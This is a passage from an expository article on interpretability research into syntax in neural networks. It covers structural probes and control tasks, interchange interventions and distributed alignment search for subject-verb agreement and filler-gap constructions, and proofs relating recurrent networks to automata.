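| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 |

BERT is an early transformer that uses the words on both sides of each word. Its lead of nearly 23 points over random weights is the important figure in the table, because the spanning-tree procedure returns a tree for any vectors, even random ones, so getting a tree is no evidence about the network. Hewitt and Manning also found that B needed no more than 64 to 128 output dimensions, although the vectors had 1,024. A companion probe, which matched the length of a word's transformed vector to the word's depth in the tree, correctly identified the topmost word in about 90 per cent of sentences.

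### Random labels

A probe learns from thousands of labelled examples, so a high score may reflect the probe's ability to learn rather than anything about the network. Hewitt and Liang designed the control task to measure this. They gave each word in the vocabulary a tag drawn at random from the 45 used in the real task. "Cat" might get tag 17 and "run" tag 3 wherever they appear. No rule of English connects the words that share a tag, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

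| Part-of-speech probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The larger probe scored a tenth of a point higher than the linear one on real tags, but it learned meaningless tags nearly as well as real ones. On a task closer to parsing, picking the word that each word depends on, a neural probe scored 92.3 per cent on real links and 93.0 per cent on arbitrary ones.

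Selectivity can also change conclusions about where information lies. A linear probe predicts parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2 per cent against 96.6), but its selectivity is higher on the second layer (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to recover from the first layer, and that probes there rely on it more.

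One reply is to use simpler probes. Linear probes and their counterparts for pairs of words were the most selective that Hewitt and Liang tried, and shrinking a neural probe to ten hidden units barely reduced its accuracy on real tags. But neural probes remained the most accurate at predicting dependency links, even after being tuned for selectivity. The vectors may therefore encode some information about trees in a form that simple probes can't extract.

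In 2020, Elena Voita and Ivan Titov proposed another reply, judging a probe by description length. This is the number of bits needed to send all the labels to someone who already has the vectors. A probe trained on the labels sent so far predicts the next batch, and each label takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the probe gave to the correct one. A label predicted with probability 0.99 takes about 0.01 bits, while one that could equally be any of 45 tags takes about 5.5. In the control task, every new word has an unpredictable tag, so the message is long even if the probe ends up with high accuracy. The message is shorter for real parts of speech because they follow rules that also cover words not in the probe's training data. Hewitt and Liang had seen a sign of the same thing when they found that training on fewer sentences made part-of-speech probes more selective.

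The control task has its own weakness. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that uses a learned prompt to get labels from a language model. The probe scored 74.48 per cent on random part-of-speech tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. By this measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although other tests in the paper pointed the opposite way. The paper's explanation is that the random tags depend on word identity, which the network's vectors contain. If so, success on the control task is partly due to the network and not only to the probe.

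Researchers still use control tasks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, presents selectivity as the standard check on probe accuracy. A control task rules out only the shortcut it was built for, and *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the check to a different shortcut. Its probes predict whether a vector taken from a model's written reasoning will help the model answer directly. Early vectors help more often than late ones, so a probe could do well just by recovering the vector's position. The control labels therefore depend on position rather than on the word.

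### Nonsense words

Word meaning is another shortcut. If "dogs", "chase" and "cats" appear in a sentence, a probe can guess from their meanings that the verb goes with both nouns. In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) removed this shortcut by replacing the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in annotated test sentences with invented words that had the right endings. "The farmers plant trees" might become "the skibs troon plosks", which has the same correct tree. They trained two kinds of probe on ordinary English, using vectors from BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa (a variant of BERT), and then tested them on the nonsense sentences.

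Every score fell. A probe that learns to produce correct trees lost an average of 15.4 percentage points across the three models, though with BERT it still scored 20.4 points above a baseline of single-word vectors and positions. The structural probe did worse. Its score here is the correlation between true and predicted distances, and its baseline is a fixed tree for each sentence length, built from the most common links at that length. The probe's lead over this baseline shrank from 0.078 to 0.037 with BERT and from 0.074 to 0.017 with RoBERTa. With GPT-2 it scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 from linking each word to the next.

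So the probes had relied partly on meaning, and published scores on ordinary text overstate how much pure syntax they recover. It is less clear whether the networks themselves are also worse at syntax than people had thought. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell point out that the drop may come from the probes, which were not trained on nonsense words because there weren't enough invented words to train on. They also warn that undirected trees are easy to predict, since a five-word sentence has only 125 possible trees and some are far more common than others.

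A later paper, *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (2025), compares how well large language models handle grammars based on hierarchy and grammars based on word order. It reports that the models did better on the hierarchical grammars, and that this advantage shrank but persisted in every model when nonsense words replaced the English ones. The neurons that mattered for the English words also overlapped substantially with those that mattered for the nonsense words. This is better evidence for syntax independent of meaning than a probe score, because it concerns the models' own performance.

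### What holds up in large language models

Structural probes also work on larger models. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025), Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues trained them on Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large. They also trained a successor, the Polar Probe, which additionally reads the type and direction of each link from the angle between word vectors. Both probes beat the raw activations and a word-order baseline by a wide margin. The researchers then tested both probes on 80,000 constructed sentences and found where they fail.

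The number of words between the two ends of a link had the largest effect. In simple sentences such as "the mouse quickly and silently moves", a gap of three words lowered accuracy on the subject-verb link by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Depth in the tree also mattered, and for words ten links down the probe did no better than the raw activations. Word predictability made little difference. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to measure syntax separately from word statistics, although even surprising words have meanings, unlike invented ones.

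The running example from the previous section is one of the hard cases. Given a sentence like "the keys to the cabinet are big", the probes tend to link "are" to both "keys" and "cabinet", which gives a wrong tree. They do even worse when the two nouns are both singular or both plural, presumably because the verb form then fits either. BERT, which can use later words, makes the mistake somewhat less often. Diego-Simón and colleagues list several possible causes: most links in the training text join neighbouring words, syntax may lie along curved surfaces that a linear map distorts, and the models themselves may get some structures wrong. Futrell and Mahowald also accept that language models' internal parses can be wrong, but hold that the models represent the kinds of structure linguists posit.

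If a model uses the recovered tree to choose its verbs, then models with better trees should make fewer grammatical mistakes. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues tested this in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) on 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They scored each model's trees with three kinds of syntax probe. They also measured how often the model gave the grammatical sentence in a pair a higher probability than the ungrammatical one, using a benchmark of 67 sets with 1,000 pairs each.

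The tree scores barely predicted how well models handled grammar. The structural probe accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation between models (adjusted R² 0.049, p = 0.117), and under 1 per cent for subject-verb agreement. The relation was significant for only one of 13 grammatical phenomena, the agreement of words like "himself" with the noun they refer to. Agarwal and colleagues distrust even that result, because a control probe trained to recover similarity in word meaning also predicted success on irregular word forms, though the two should be unrelated.

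Many of the models score high on such benchmarks, which leaves less variation to predict, so a weak correlation across 32 models could hide a real connection. The tests within each model are harder to dismiss. In three of the four difficult sets examined closely, the probe got the crucial link right while the model got the sentence wrong, or the reverse, about 40 to 60 per cent of the time in most models, which is roughly what chance would produce. Only 8 of the 67 sets had at least five models whose trees were significantly better for the sentences they judged correctly.

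Work from 2026 suggests that the trees used to train probes may also be too poor a description. Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, trained structural probes for 13 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters and applied them to questions such as these:

| Question | Links between the inner subject and verb | Probe distance between them |
|---|---|---|
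| What did she see him eat? | 1 | baseline |
| What did she expect him to eat? | 1 | longer |
| What did she think he ate? | 1 | shorter |

The annotated trees always put "him" or "he" one link from the verb, so a probe that recovered only what it was trained on would give equal distances. But the distances differed, as the table shows, in all 13 models at a majority of layers. The differences were modest, about 0.1 to 0.3 on a baseline of 2 to 3. The extra "to" could explain why the second distance is longer, but word order can't explain why the third is shorter.

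Chen and Chin connect the pattern to phases, which in Chomsky's later theory are stretches of a sentence that the grammar completes and then closes off. "He ate" is a complete clause, and they assume that words inside the same phase have more similar vectors. But phase theory isn't about vectors, and on their account the tensed clause has one boundary that pushes the words apart and another that pulls them together. The theory gives no way to tell which is stronger, so the result is better evidence against the simpler explanations than for phases in particular. When they replaced the main verb's vector with one from another type of sentence, leaving the words unchanged, the probe distances shifted in all the predicted ways in 8 of the 13 models. That suggests the information affects later vectors, but they leave open whether it affects what the models write.

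### Features that dominate the vectors

In the toy sentence, the third number in each vector had nothing to do with the tree, but until B removed it, it determined which words looked close. Something similar happens in trained networks. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network trained to compute two yes-or-no features of its input, an easy one that a weighted sum can compute and a hard one that it can't. The network learned both perfectly, and its last step treated them the same way. But in the layer just before that step, the easy feature accounted for over 50 per cent of the variation in the activations and the hard one for about 5 per cent.

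Several common methods treat variation as a sign of importance, which makes them misleading here. A plot of the main directions of variation shows clusters for the easy feature but no visible trace of the hard one. Comparing networks by which inputs they represent as similar can also mislead, because a network trained on both features looks much like one trained only on the easy feature and very unlike one trained only on the hard feature. Some networks trained on the same hard tasks even look less like each other than like networks trained on easy tasks.

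Lampinen and colleagues trace part of the bias to the order of learning, since networks usually learn easy features first, and the gap narrows if training starts with the hard one. The other part arises because a network can compute a hard feature in several ways. To tell whether exactly one of two inputs is 1, which is the parity problem for strings of length two, a network can first compute "at least one" and "both", or "only the left" and "only the right". These methods produce different intermediate values, and one set can't always be converted into the other. The demonstrations use small networks and artificial features, but Lampinen and colleagues report similar biases in transformers.

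A supervised probe is less exposed to this problem than a similarity measure, because training can pick out a feature with little variation. In the small network, a linear probe on the last hidden layer could recover the hard feature, since the network's own final step does the same. Probing earlier layers is riskier. If syntax resembles the hard feature, different networks may encode it in different ways, and a linear probe may find only the simple parts. A low score is then weak evidence that the information is absent, and how easily a probe finds something is a poor guide to how much the network relies on it.

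### Present and used

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use a chatbot's refusal to answer to illustrate what a probe result supports. If activations at some layer predict refusal, one may say that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes it, because an earlier layer could encode something else that affects both the activations and the refusal. Hewitt makes a similar concession in *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a plain-language account of the structural probe: a probe shows whether a model encodes a property in a form that this kind of probe can extract, which is only a proxy for whether the model has learned it.

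The same limit applies to how the information is organised. The structural probe shows that a linear map can recover much of the pattern of distances between words in an annotated tree. A grammar also specifies which word in each pair depends on the other, what kind of dependency it is, and which words form a phrase. The distances do not specify any order of steps either, so they leave open whether the network builds a tree as it reads or arrives at similar distances in some other way.

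A model can store information without using it. The earlier machine for "the keys to the cabinet are" stored whether each noun was singular or plural, but used only the first noun's number to choose the verb. A probe trained on that machine's states would recover both numbers with perfect accuracy, but its scores would not show that the number of "cabinet" has no effect on the verb. To find that out, a researcher has to change the stored number of "cabinet" and see whether the verb changes.

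## Changing activations to test a linguistic variable

To test whether a network uses a subject's grammatical number to choose a verb, a researcher can change that number in the network's activations. For example, if the input is "the key to the cabinet" and the researcher changes the subject's number from singular to plural, the network should give "are" a higher probability than "is". The main difficulty is identifying which part of the activations encodes the number.

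Causal abstraction is a general theory of such experiments. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) compares two models of the same process, a detailed one such as a neural network and a simple one such as a short algorithm. The simple model is an abstraction of the detailed one if corresponding changes to both always lead to corresponding results.

### Swapping the number of a subject

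The simple model for agreement can have just two inputs, the nouns in "the key(s) to the cabinet(s)". A variable called "subject number" copies the number of the first noun, and the model outputs "are" if that variable is plural and "is" if it is singular.

A toy network might hold two numbers after reading the phrase. It chooses "are" if their sum is positive and "is" otherwise.

| Phrase | Vector | Sum | Verb |
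|---|---|---|---|
| the key to the cabinet | [−2, 0] | −2 | is |
| the keys to the cabinet | [0, 2] | 2 | are |
| the key to the cabinets | [0, −2] | −2 | is |
| the keys to the cabinets | [2, 0] | 2 | are |

An alignment map specifies which part of the vector stands for "subject number" and which of its values count as singular or plural. In the procedure that Geiger and colleagues describe, the researcher chooses the part, and the inputs determine the labels. The value that part has after "the keys to the cabinet" counts as plural because the symbolic variable is plural for that phrase. A value that no input produces gets no label. If phrases with singular and plural subjects produce the same value, the abstraction fails.

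The experiment itself, an interchange intervention, has four steps:

1. Run the network on a base input, say "the key to the cabinet", and on a source input, say "the keys to the cabinets".
2. In the base run, replace the chosen part of the vector with the same part from the source run, and let the network choose a verb.
3. Do the same in the symbolic model: give it the base nouns, but set "subject number" to its value for the source, which here is plural. The model outputs "are".
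4. Check whether the two verbs match.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of swaps in which they match. With four phrases, each serving as base and as source, there are 16 swaps.

Suppose the researcher guesses that the first entry of the vector is the subject's number. In the example above, the base vector [−2, 0] becomes [2, 0] and the network chooses "are", as predicted. But if the source is "the keys to the cabinet", the base vector becomes [0, 0] and the network wrongly chooses "is". The verb matches the prediction in 11 of the 16 swaps (69 per cent), and the second entry does no better, because each entry mixes the numbers of both nouns. This was already visible in the labels, since the first entry is 0 after both "the keys to the cabinet" and "the key to the cabinets".

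The subject's number lies along a diagonal. Let a be the vector [1, 1]/√2, which has length one. To swap only the part of the base vector b that lies along a, one computes

b + ((s − b) · a) a

where s is the source vector and the dot means multiplying entry by entry and adding up. With b = [−2, 0] and s = [2, 0], the result is [−2, 0] + [2, 2] = [0, 2]. That is exactly the network's vector for "the keys to the cabinet", so the swap has made "key" plural and left "cabinet" singular. All 16 swaps along this direction give the right verb.

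The perpendicular direction, [1, −1]/√2, holds whether "cabinet" is singular or plural. Swapping the value along this direction never changes the verb, so this network stores that information without using it.

Accuracy figures need a baseline. If a researcher mistook this unused direction for the subject's number, the verbs would still match the source subject in half the swaps, because in half of them the base and source subjects have the same number. Testing only pairs with different subject numbers would reduce the accuracy to zero. Swapping the entire vector also scores 100 per cent, since the network then does what it would have done with the source. A high score is therefore weak evidence of where the network encodes the subject's number, unless the swap leaves other information in place.

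### Learning which direction to swap

In a real network nobody knows the right direction in advance, so distributed alignment search learns it. It looks for a rotation of the space after which a few coordinates hold the variable, swaps those coordinates and rotates back. If one coordinate is enough, this is the formula above, and only a has to be learned. Training starts from an arbitrary a, makes swaps between many pairs of sentences, and adjusts a so that the network's output moves towards what the symbolic model predicts. The network's weights stay fixed. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced a variant that also learns how many coordinates to swap.

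Geiger and colleagues describe an early success with a small network that receives two pairs of shapes and must answer "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. This algorithm was not apparent from the trained network's weights, but it was an abstraction of the network after a learned rotation of a hidden layer.

Unlike a probe, distributed alignment search is trained to change the network's behaviour. McCoy and colleagues' "constituent surgery" avoids training on the intervention by first fitting a hypothesis about how vectors encode structure. Restricting the search to rotations also matters. Researchers have since proved that, under mild assumptions, an unrestricted alignment map can make almost any network fit almost any algorithm. But rotations may be too strict. Geiger and colleagues mention recurrent networks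 whose "onion" representations no rotation can separate into variables, so a failed search doesn't show that a variable is absent.

### Do questions and clefts share a mechanism?

In "I know who the man liked", the object of "liked" is missing from its usual place, and "who" supplies it. Linguists call "who" the filler and the empty place the gap. Many constructions have this form, and most theories of syntax treat them as related. Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, tested whether language models do the same. They studied seven constructions, each in pairs with and without a gap, such as these:

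| Construction | With a gap | Without a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded question | I know who the man liked. | I know that the man liked him |
| Cleft | It was the boy that the man liked. | It was clear that the man liked the boy |
| Topicalization | Actually, the boy the man liked. | Actually, the man liked the boy |

After "liked", a model should predict a full stop if a filler came earlier in the sentence and an object if not. Boguraev and colleagues learned a single direction that switches this prediction in one construction, then swapped activations along the same direction in another. If the direction from embedded questions makes a model predict a full stop after "It was clear that the man liked", the two constructions share something that affects the model's behaviour.

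They ran this on three Pythia models, with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, learning separate directions for every layer and every position from the filler onwards. Each training set had 200 sentences and their counterparts, and for the smallest model they tested on 400 others. Their measure, called "odds", is the logarithm of the shift in relative probability. If a model gives "him" eight times the probability of a full stop before the swap, and the full stop four times the probability of "him" afterwards, the odds have shifted by a factor of 32, which scores about 3.5. A shift from eight-to-one to two-to-one scores 1.4 even though the model still prefers "him", so a positive score does not necessarily mean that the prediction changed.

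Directions learned from some constructions transferred to constructions left out of training. In single-clause sentences, transfer was significantly stronger at every position than in two controls. One control was subject-verb agreement, which spans a similar distance without a gap. The other compared verbs that take an object, such as "liked", with verbs that don't, such as "ran". The same next words were expected there as in the filler-gap sentences, so a direction that only encoded "expect a full stop" should have worked there too.

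Transfer was stronger when the fillers were both animate ("who") or both inanimate ("what"), although animacy plays little part in the usual accounts of these constructions. Directions learned from frequent constructions tended to work on other constructions, and rare constructions such as pseudo-clefts ("Who the man liked was ...") responded well to directions learned from others. Boguraev and colleagues suggest that rare constructions appear too seldom in training data for models to develop separate mechanisms for them. But relative clauses, the most frequent of the seven constructions, transferred poorly to the others, and topicalization responded weakly even though it is rare. They suggest that these two are linguistically unlike the rest, which is plausible, but they proposed this after seeing the results, and it rests on only seven constructions.

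Directions learned on one-clause sentences also worked less well in two-clause sentences. Their effect stayed strong through the first subject, dropped at the first verb and recovered by the second verb. A model that reads from left to right has no evidence of a second clause until it reaches a verb like "say". A grammar that treats the dependency the same way regardless of how many clauses it crosses doesn't predict this drop.

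### Successors in 2026

In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, Kumon and Yanaka (2026) returned to the seven constructions with a method that requires no training. They copied whole activations of individual components from one run to another, in Pythia and Gemma 3 models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. In the smallest Pythia model, the same three attention heads (units that each copy information between tokens) mattered most at the verb in every construction. Two were in layer 7 and one was in layer 9. A control task, naming the country of a capital city, showed a different pattern. Strengthening the components they identified also improved the models' judgments of which sentences are acceptable.

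Kumon and Yanaka found no such common mechanism for words like "any" and "ever", which are fine in "No student has liked any" but not in "The student has liked any". Negation, conditionals and superlatives all license these words, but the components that mattered differed among them. They suggest that licensing depends on meaning as well as structure, in ways that vary between constructions. Interventions can therefore distinguish a linguistic category that has a common counterpart in a network from one that doesn't seem to have one.

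Kumon and Yanaka also tested distributed alignment search on sentences built from entirely new vocabulary. Its results fluctuated considerably, which suggests that it had partly learned the training words. The results from copying activations were stable. Kumon and Yanaka add that the 2025 study's check across animate and inanimate fillers did not fully test for this problem, because some output words overlapped. The exact directions found in 2025 are less secure, but the claim that filler-gap constructions share a mechanism survives, since it now has support from a method that cannot overfit.

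Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, asked whether a direction learned in one language works in another. They used four models with 1 to 3.4 billion parameters and fifteen languages, though not every language for every construction. For number agreement, they used sentences very similar to the running example, such as "the man near the cabinet is" and "the men near the cabinet are", with counterparts like the Italian "gli uomini vicino alla tavola sono". They also tested filler-gap questions and the choice between "he" and "she" after a name.

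Directions transferred between languages for all three constructions, significantly better than in controls that paired the same phrases with unrelated words or applied a direction to a different construction. Transfer was stronger between languages with similar syntax. In a regression that measured syntactic difference using databases of syntactic features, its coefficient was negative and significant at all nine positions tested, ranging from −0.32 to −1.04. Language family had a less consistent effect, and transfer did not differ significantly with model size. To check for overfitting, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues also tried new output words for agreement and filler-gap sentences, and transfer stayed broadly above the controls. If a direction trained on English also makes an Italian verb plural, it is unlikely to reflect only a few English nouns.

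This study also gives evidence on whether a transformer carries the subject's number through the phrase or only retrieves it at the verb. Swaps at "near" also changed the verb. Swaps worked in early layers at the subject, in middle layers at the words after it, and in late layers at the last word before the verb. So in these models at least some of the number information seems to travel through the phrase, though this doesn't rule out a direct route.

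### Success through a dormant pathway

A swap can have the predicted effect without touching the variable that the network normally uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show this with a network that simply copies its input. It turns an input x into three hidden values, [x, 0, x], and its output is

0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third

so the output is x. The first hidden value is disconnected, since nothing reads it. The second is dormant: it could affect the output, but it is always 0. Only the third carries the input to the output.

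Let the base input be 1 and the source input 5, and swap along the direction [1, 1, 0]/√2, which leaves out the third value. The difference between the hidden vectors is [4, 0, 4], and its part along the chosen direction is [2, 2, 0]. Adding this to the base vector [1, 0, 1] gives [3, 2, 1], and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The swap has succeeded completely, although the third value is still 1. It used the difference between the inputs in the disconnected value to change the dormant one. No input could produce the vector [3, 2, 1], because the second value is always 0 in normal use. In the toy agreement network, by contrast, the swap produced a vector that belonged to a real phrase.

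Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences that name two people, say Mary and John, and then break off after words like "John gave a bottle of milk to". The right answer here is "Mary". They tried to swap the information about which name came first. They tried this inside an MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token's vector separately, and in the token's main vector, which runs from layer to layer. The MLP expands the vector from 768 entries to 3,072 and compresses it again, so at least 2,304 dimensions inside it are disconnected.

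| What they swapped in layer 8 | Fall in preference for the right name (%) | Predictions flipped (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All activations inside the MLP | −8 | 0.0 |
| One learned direction inside the MLP | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| One learned direction in the main vector | 140.7 | 74.8 |

A fall of 100 per cent means that the model no longer prefers either name. Changing one direction inside the MLP had a far larger effect than changing all of the MLP's activations together, which is suspicious. Removing the disconnected part of that direction also eliminated most of its effect. The direction in the main vector passed further checks, and Makelov and colleagues consider it a faithful representation of the order of the names.

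Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion" and to the test for it. They apply the test to the third hidden value in the copying network, which everyone agrees carries the input. Its direction, [0, 0, 1], splits into a part that has no effect on the output, [0, −0.4, 0.8], and a remainder, [0, 0.4, 0.2]. Swapping along the remainder alone raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, instead of to 5, so the test would label this direction illusory too. Makelov and colleagues had already noted that the roles of the hidden values in this small network depend partly on how it is described, since rotating the values exchanges their roles. They argue that in GPT-2 such a rotation would have to mix the activations of separate components.

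Wu and colleagues also reject the evidence from GPT-2. They count flipping 4 per cent of predictions as finding nothing, and their own runs also flipped about 4 per cent inside the MLP, compared with 70 per cent in the main vector. They point out that a fall in preference can look large when the probabilities have barely changed. If the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference has fallen by about half, but the prediction is the same. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often contribute to one signal, so a component can matter without flipping the prediction on its own. In another experiment, on facts, Makelov and colleagues learned a direction from a single pair of sentences. Wu and colleagues reply that such a direction may only implement "return the source's answer", and that a direction should be tested on many examples it was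 not trained on.

Makelov and colleagues establish that a successful swap is not enough to show that a network normally uses the direction. Wu and colleagues don't refute this, but they show that removing the disconnected part can't by itself identify misleading swaps, and that high accuracy on new examples is better evidence than a shift in preference. The main filler-gap and multilingual results come from swaps in the main vector, where Makelov and colleagues think the problem is less likely. However, those results rely on a measure of relative probability, which has the weakness Wu and colleagues describe. *Causal Drawbridges* (2026), which applies the same method to structures that block filler-gap dependencies, also learns directions inside MLPs, where the problem is most worrying.

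### Three kinds of claim

Joshi and colleagues sort claims about networks using a ladder proposed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl (not the Pearl who replied to Dunbar). Applied to agreement, its three rungs look like this:

| Kind of claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Association | The vectors after plural subjects differ from those after singular ones |
| Effect of an intervention | Swapping this direction makes "are" more likely, on average, in the sentences tested |
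| Counterfactual | In this sentence, the model would have chosen "is" if its record of the subject's number had been singular |

Probes support the first kind of claim, and swaps support the second. The third is harder to support than it looks, even in an artificial network, where one can rerun the same sentence and change a single vector. The rerun shows what would have happened with a different vector. But the claim is about the model's record of the subject's number, and the rerun can't show that the direction changed in the vector was that record rather than a normally inactive pathway that leads to the same verb.

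A successful swap shows that changing the direction is enough to change the verb. It doesn't also show that the direction is necessary, because the network may have other ways to reach the same answer. Joshi and colleagues recommend testing both sufficiency and necessity, and object to calling a set of components "the" mechanism after testing only one. They compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them, and found that about half could be read as claiming more than the method supports. They call these gaps potential because a verb like "encodes" may just be a convention. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) words its claim strongly, taking high interchange accuracy to mean that the network faithfully implements the hypothesis. Wu and colleagues are more careful. Even when accuracy is 100 per cent, they call the symbolic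 model faithful only for the interventions performed.

Joshi and colleagues also distinguish explanations that are ontologically faithful, meaning they describe what is really there, from those that are instrumentally adequate, meaning they serve a purpose such as prediction or control. Someone who wants to correct a model's agreement errors needs only a direction that reliably changes the verb. The mapping problem seems to require ontological faithfulness, but several descriptions may fit the experiments equally well. Wu and colleagues compare the copying network to the formula x − x + x, which copies x in two ways, with no better reason to call one of them the real one. Joshi and colleagues would claim only the structure shared by all the descriptions that fit. For agreement, that might be a distinction between singular and plural that holds for new nouns and controls the verb, without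 specifying a particular set of axes.

### A test, and what it would take to test a machine

Geiger and colleagues place causal abstraction at Marr's algorithmic level because it deals with the steps between input and output. But the theory is a way to test proposed intermediate levels, not a level itself, because it doesn't specify what the steps are. It applies equally to a comparison of shapes and to a sorting procedure, and it would also apply to an automaton or a scheme of words and positions.

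Most language experiments so far have also tested very little of an intermediate level. Their symbolic model has one variable with two values, such as "singular or plural" or "gap or no gap", and that variable could come straight from a grammar. These experiments support a direct match between a grammatical distinction and a direction in vector space, which is more than a probe can do, but they don't test an account of how the value changes from word to word.

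Any description meant as an account of a network's procedure should pass a test of this kind, though not every useful description is meant that way. Futrell and Mahowald's real patterns need not correspond to any one part of the network. Smolensky's branch-swapping network has no symbolic steps between input and output, so it has no intermediate symbolic state to swap. The automaton for "the keys to the cabinet are" is meant as an account of the procedure, and testing it properly would take several swaps. Changing the state after "keys" should also change it after "to" and after "cabinet". A later swap should override an earlier one, and changing the stored number of "cabinet", if the network stores one, should not affect the verb.

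## Proofs about which machines a network can carry out

Some proofs establish which class of automata a network architecture can match, where an architecture is the network's wiring with its weights left unspecified. Such a proof lets a researcher rule out some machines before looking at any activations, because no choice of weights would let a network with that architecture carry them out.

What a network can be proved to compute depends on the proof's assumptions about numerical precision and computing time. In 1992 Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag showed that a simple recurrent network can imitate any computer program if its numbers can have unlimited digits and it can keep computing after the input ends. Merrill (2019), in *Sequential Neural Networks as Automata*, instead allows the network one update per symbol and lets the number of bits in each value grow only with the logarithm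 of the input's length. Under these limits, the same network can accept exactly the regular languages, so it is equal in power to a finite automaton.

### From soft gates to switches

To get discrete states out of continuous values, Merrill multiplies all the weights by one factor and lets the factor grow without limit. Merrill's 2021 notes call the result a saturated network. A single unit is enough to show the effect. This one is meant to remember whether a string of 0s and 1s has contained a 1 so far:

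hₜ = σ(ρ(2hₜ₋₁ + 2xₜ − 1))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and ρ is the scaling factor. The unit starts at 0.

| String read so far | Value with ρ = 1 | Value with ρ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.99995 |
| 10 | 0.614 | 0.99995 |
| 1000 | 0.528 | 0.99995 |
| 0000 | 0.472 | 0.00005 |

With ρ = 1 the value drifts towards 0.5 during any run of 0s, so the unit's values after 1000 and 0000 gradually become harder to tell apart. With ρ = 10 the value stays very close to 1 or 0. In the limit it is exactly 1 or 0, and the unit is an automaton with two states, "no 1 yet" and "a 1 has occurred".

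A saturated network with k such units has at most 2ᵏ states, so it can't do more than a finite automaton. Merrill proves that such networks can do as much by constructing one with a unit for every pair of a state and a symbol. The pairs are necessary for cases like parity, where a single unit can't compute the next state directly. It would have to turn on when exactly one of "the state is odd" and "the symbol is 1" is true, and no weighted sum picks out that case. With pairs, the unit for "even, 1" turns on when the machine is in "even" and reads a 1. On the string 1101, the active units are "even, 1", "odd, 1", "even, 0" and then "even, 1". Each unit only checks the current symbol and whether the previously active unit leads to its own state. The last active unit leads to "odd", so the network accepts.

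Long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) are recurrent networks with an extra vector, the cell state, which they change by addition. After saturation, every entry of the cell state follows the rule

cₜ = a cₜ₋₁ + b

where a is 0 or 1 and b is −1, 0 or 1. The entry can therefore count up, count down, stay put or start again, much like the counters that recognise aⁿbⁿ. After n symbols it has a value between −n and n, whereas the values in a simple recurrent network never leave the range from −1 to 1. Merrill concludes that LSTMs behave like counter machines. Gated recurrent units, a popular simplification of LSTMs, lose the ability to count and fall back to the regular languages.

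Convolutional networks are weaker still. The kind Merrill studies reads the string through a window of fixed width and keeps only the highest value that each detector reaches anywhere. Such a network can't recognise strings of a's with exactly one b, a task for which a finite automaton needs only three states. If a string has two b's further apart than the width of the window, every window contains at most one b. The windows have the same contents as in a string with one b, so the highest values are the same and the network gives the same answer. Convolutional networks can, however, check any rule about short stretches of neighbouring symbols, and linguists have used such rules to describe the sound patterns of languages.

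### Weighted automata as recurrent networks

Saturation relates a network to an automaton only in a limit. A weighted automaton, by contrast, is exactly the same thing as a linear second-order recurrent network. "Second-order" means that the network multiplies entries of its state by entries of its input:

hₜ[k] = Σ A[i, j, k] × hₜ₋₁[i] × xₜ[j]

The sum runs over all i and j, and "linear" means that no squashing function follows. If xₜ has a 1 in the place for the current symbol and 0 everywhere else, the terms for other symbols vanish, leaving the old state multiplied by the current symbol's matrix. This is, by definition, a weighted automaton's update. Conversely, one can stack any weighted automaton's matrices to form A. Guillaume Rabusseau, Tianyu Li and Doina Precup published this equivalence in 2019. It does not cover the ordinary recurrent network, which adds the input's contribution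 to the state's and then squashes the sum.

Equality with a weighted automaton does not limit a network's memory to a fixed number of states. Merrill's notes describe a weighted automaton that computes the value of a binary number. Its state can be written as [1, v], where v starts at 0, becomes 2v on reading 0 and becomes 2v + 1 on reading 1. The string 101 takes v through 1, 2 and 5. After n digits v can have 2ⁿ different values, so the number of possible states grows with the length of the input, although each state contains only two numbers.

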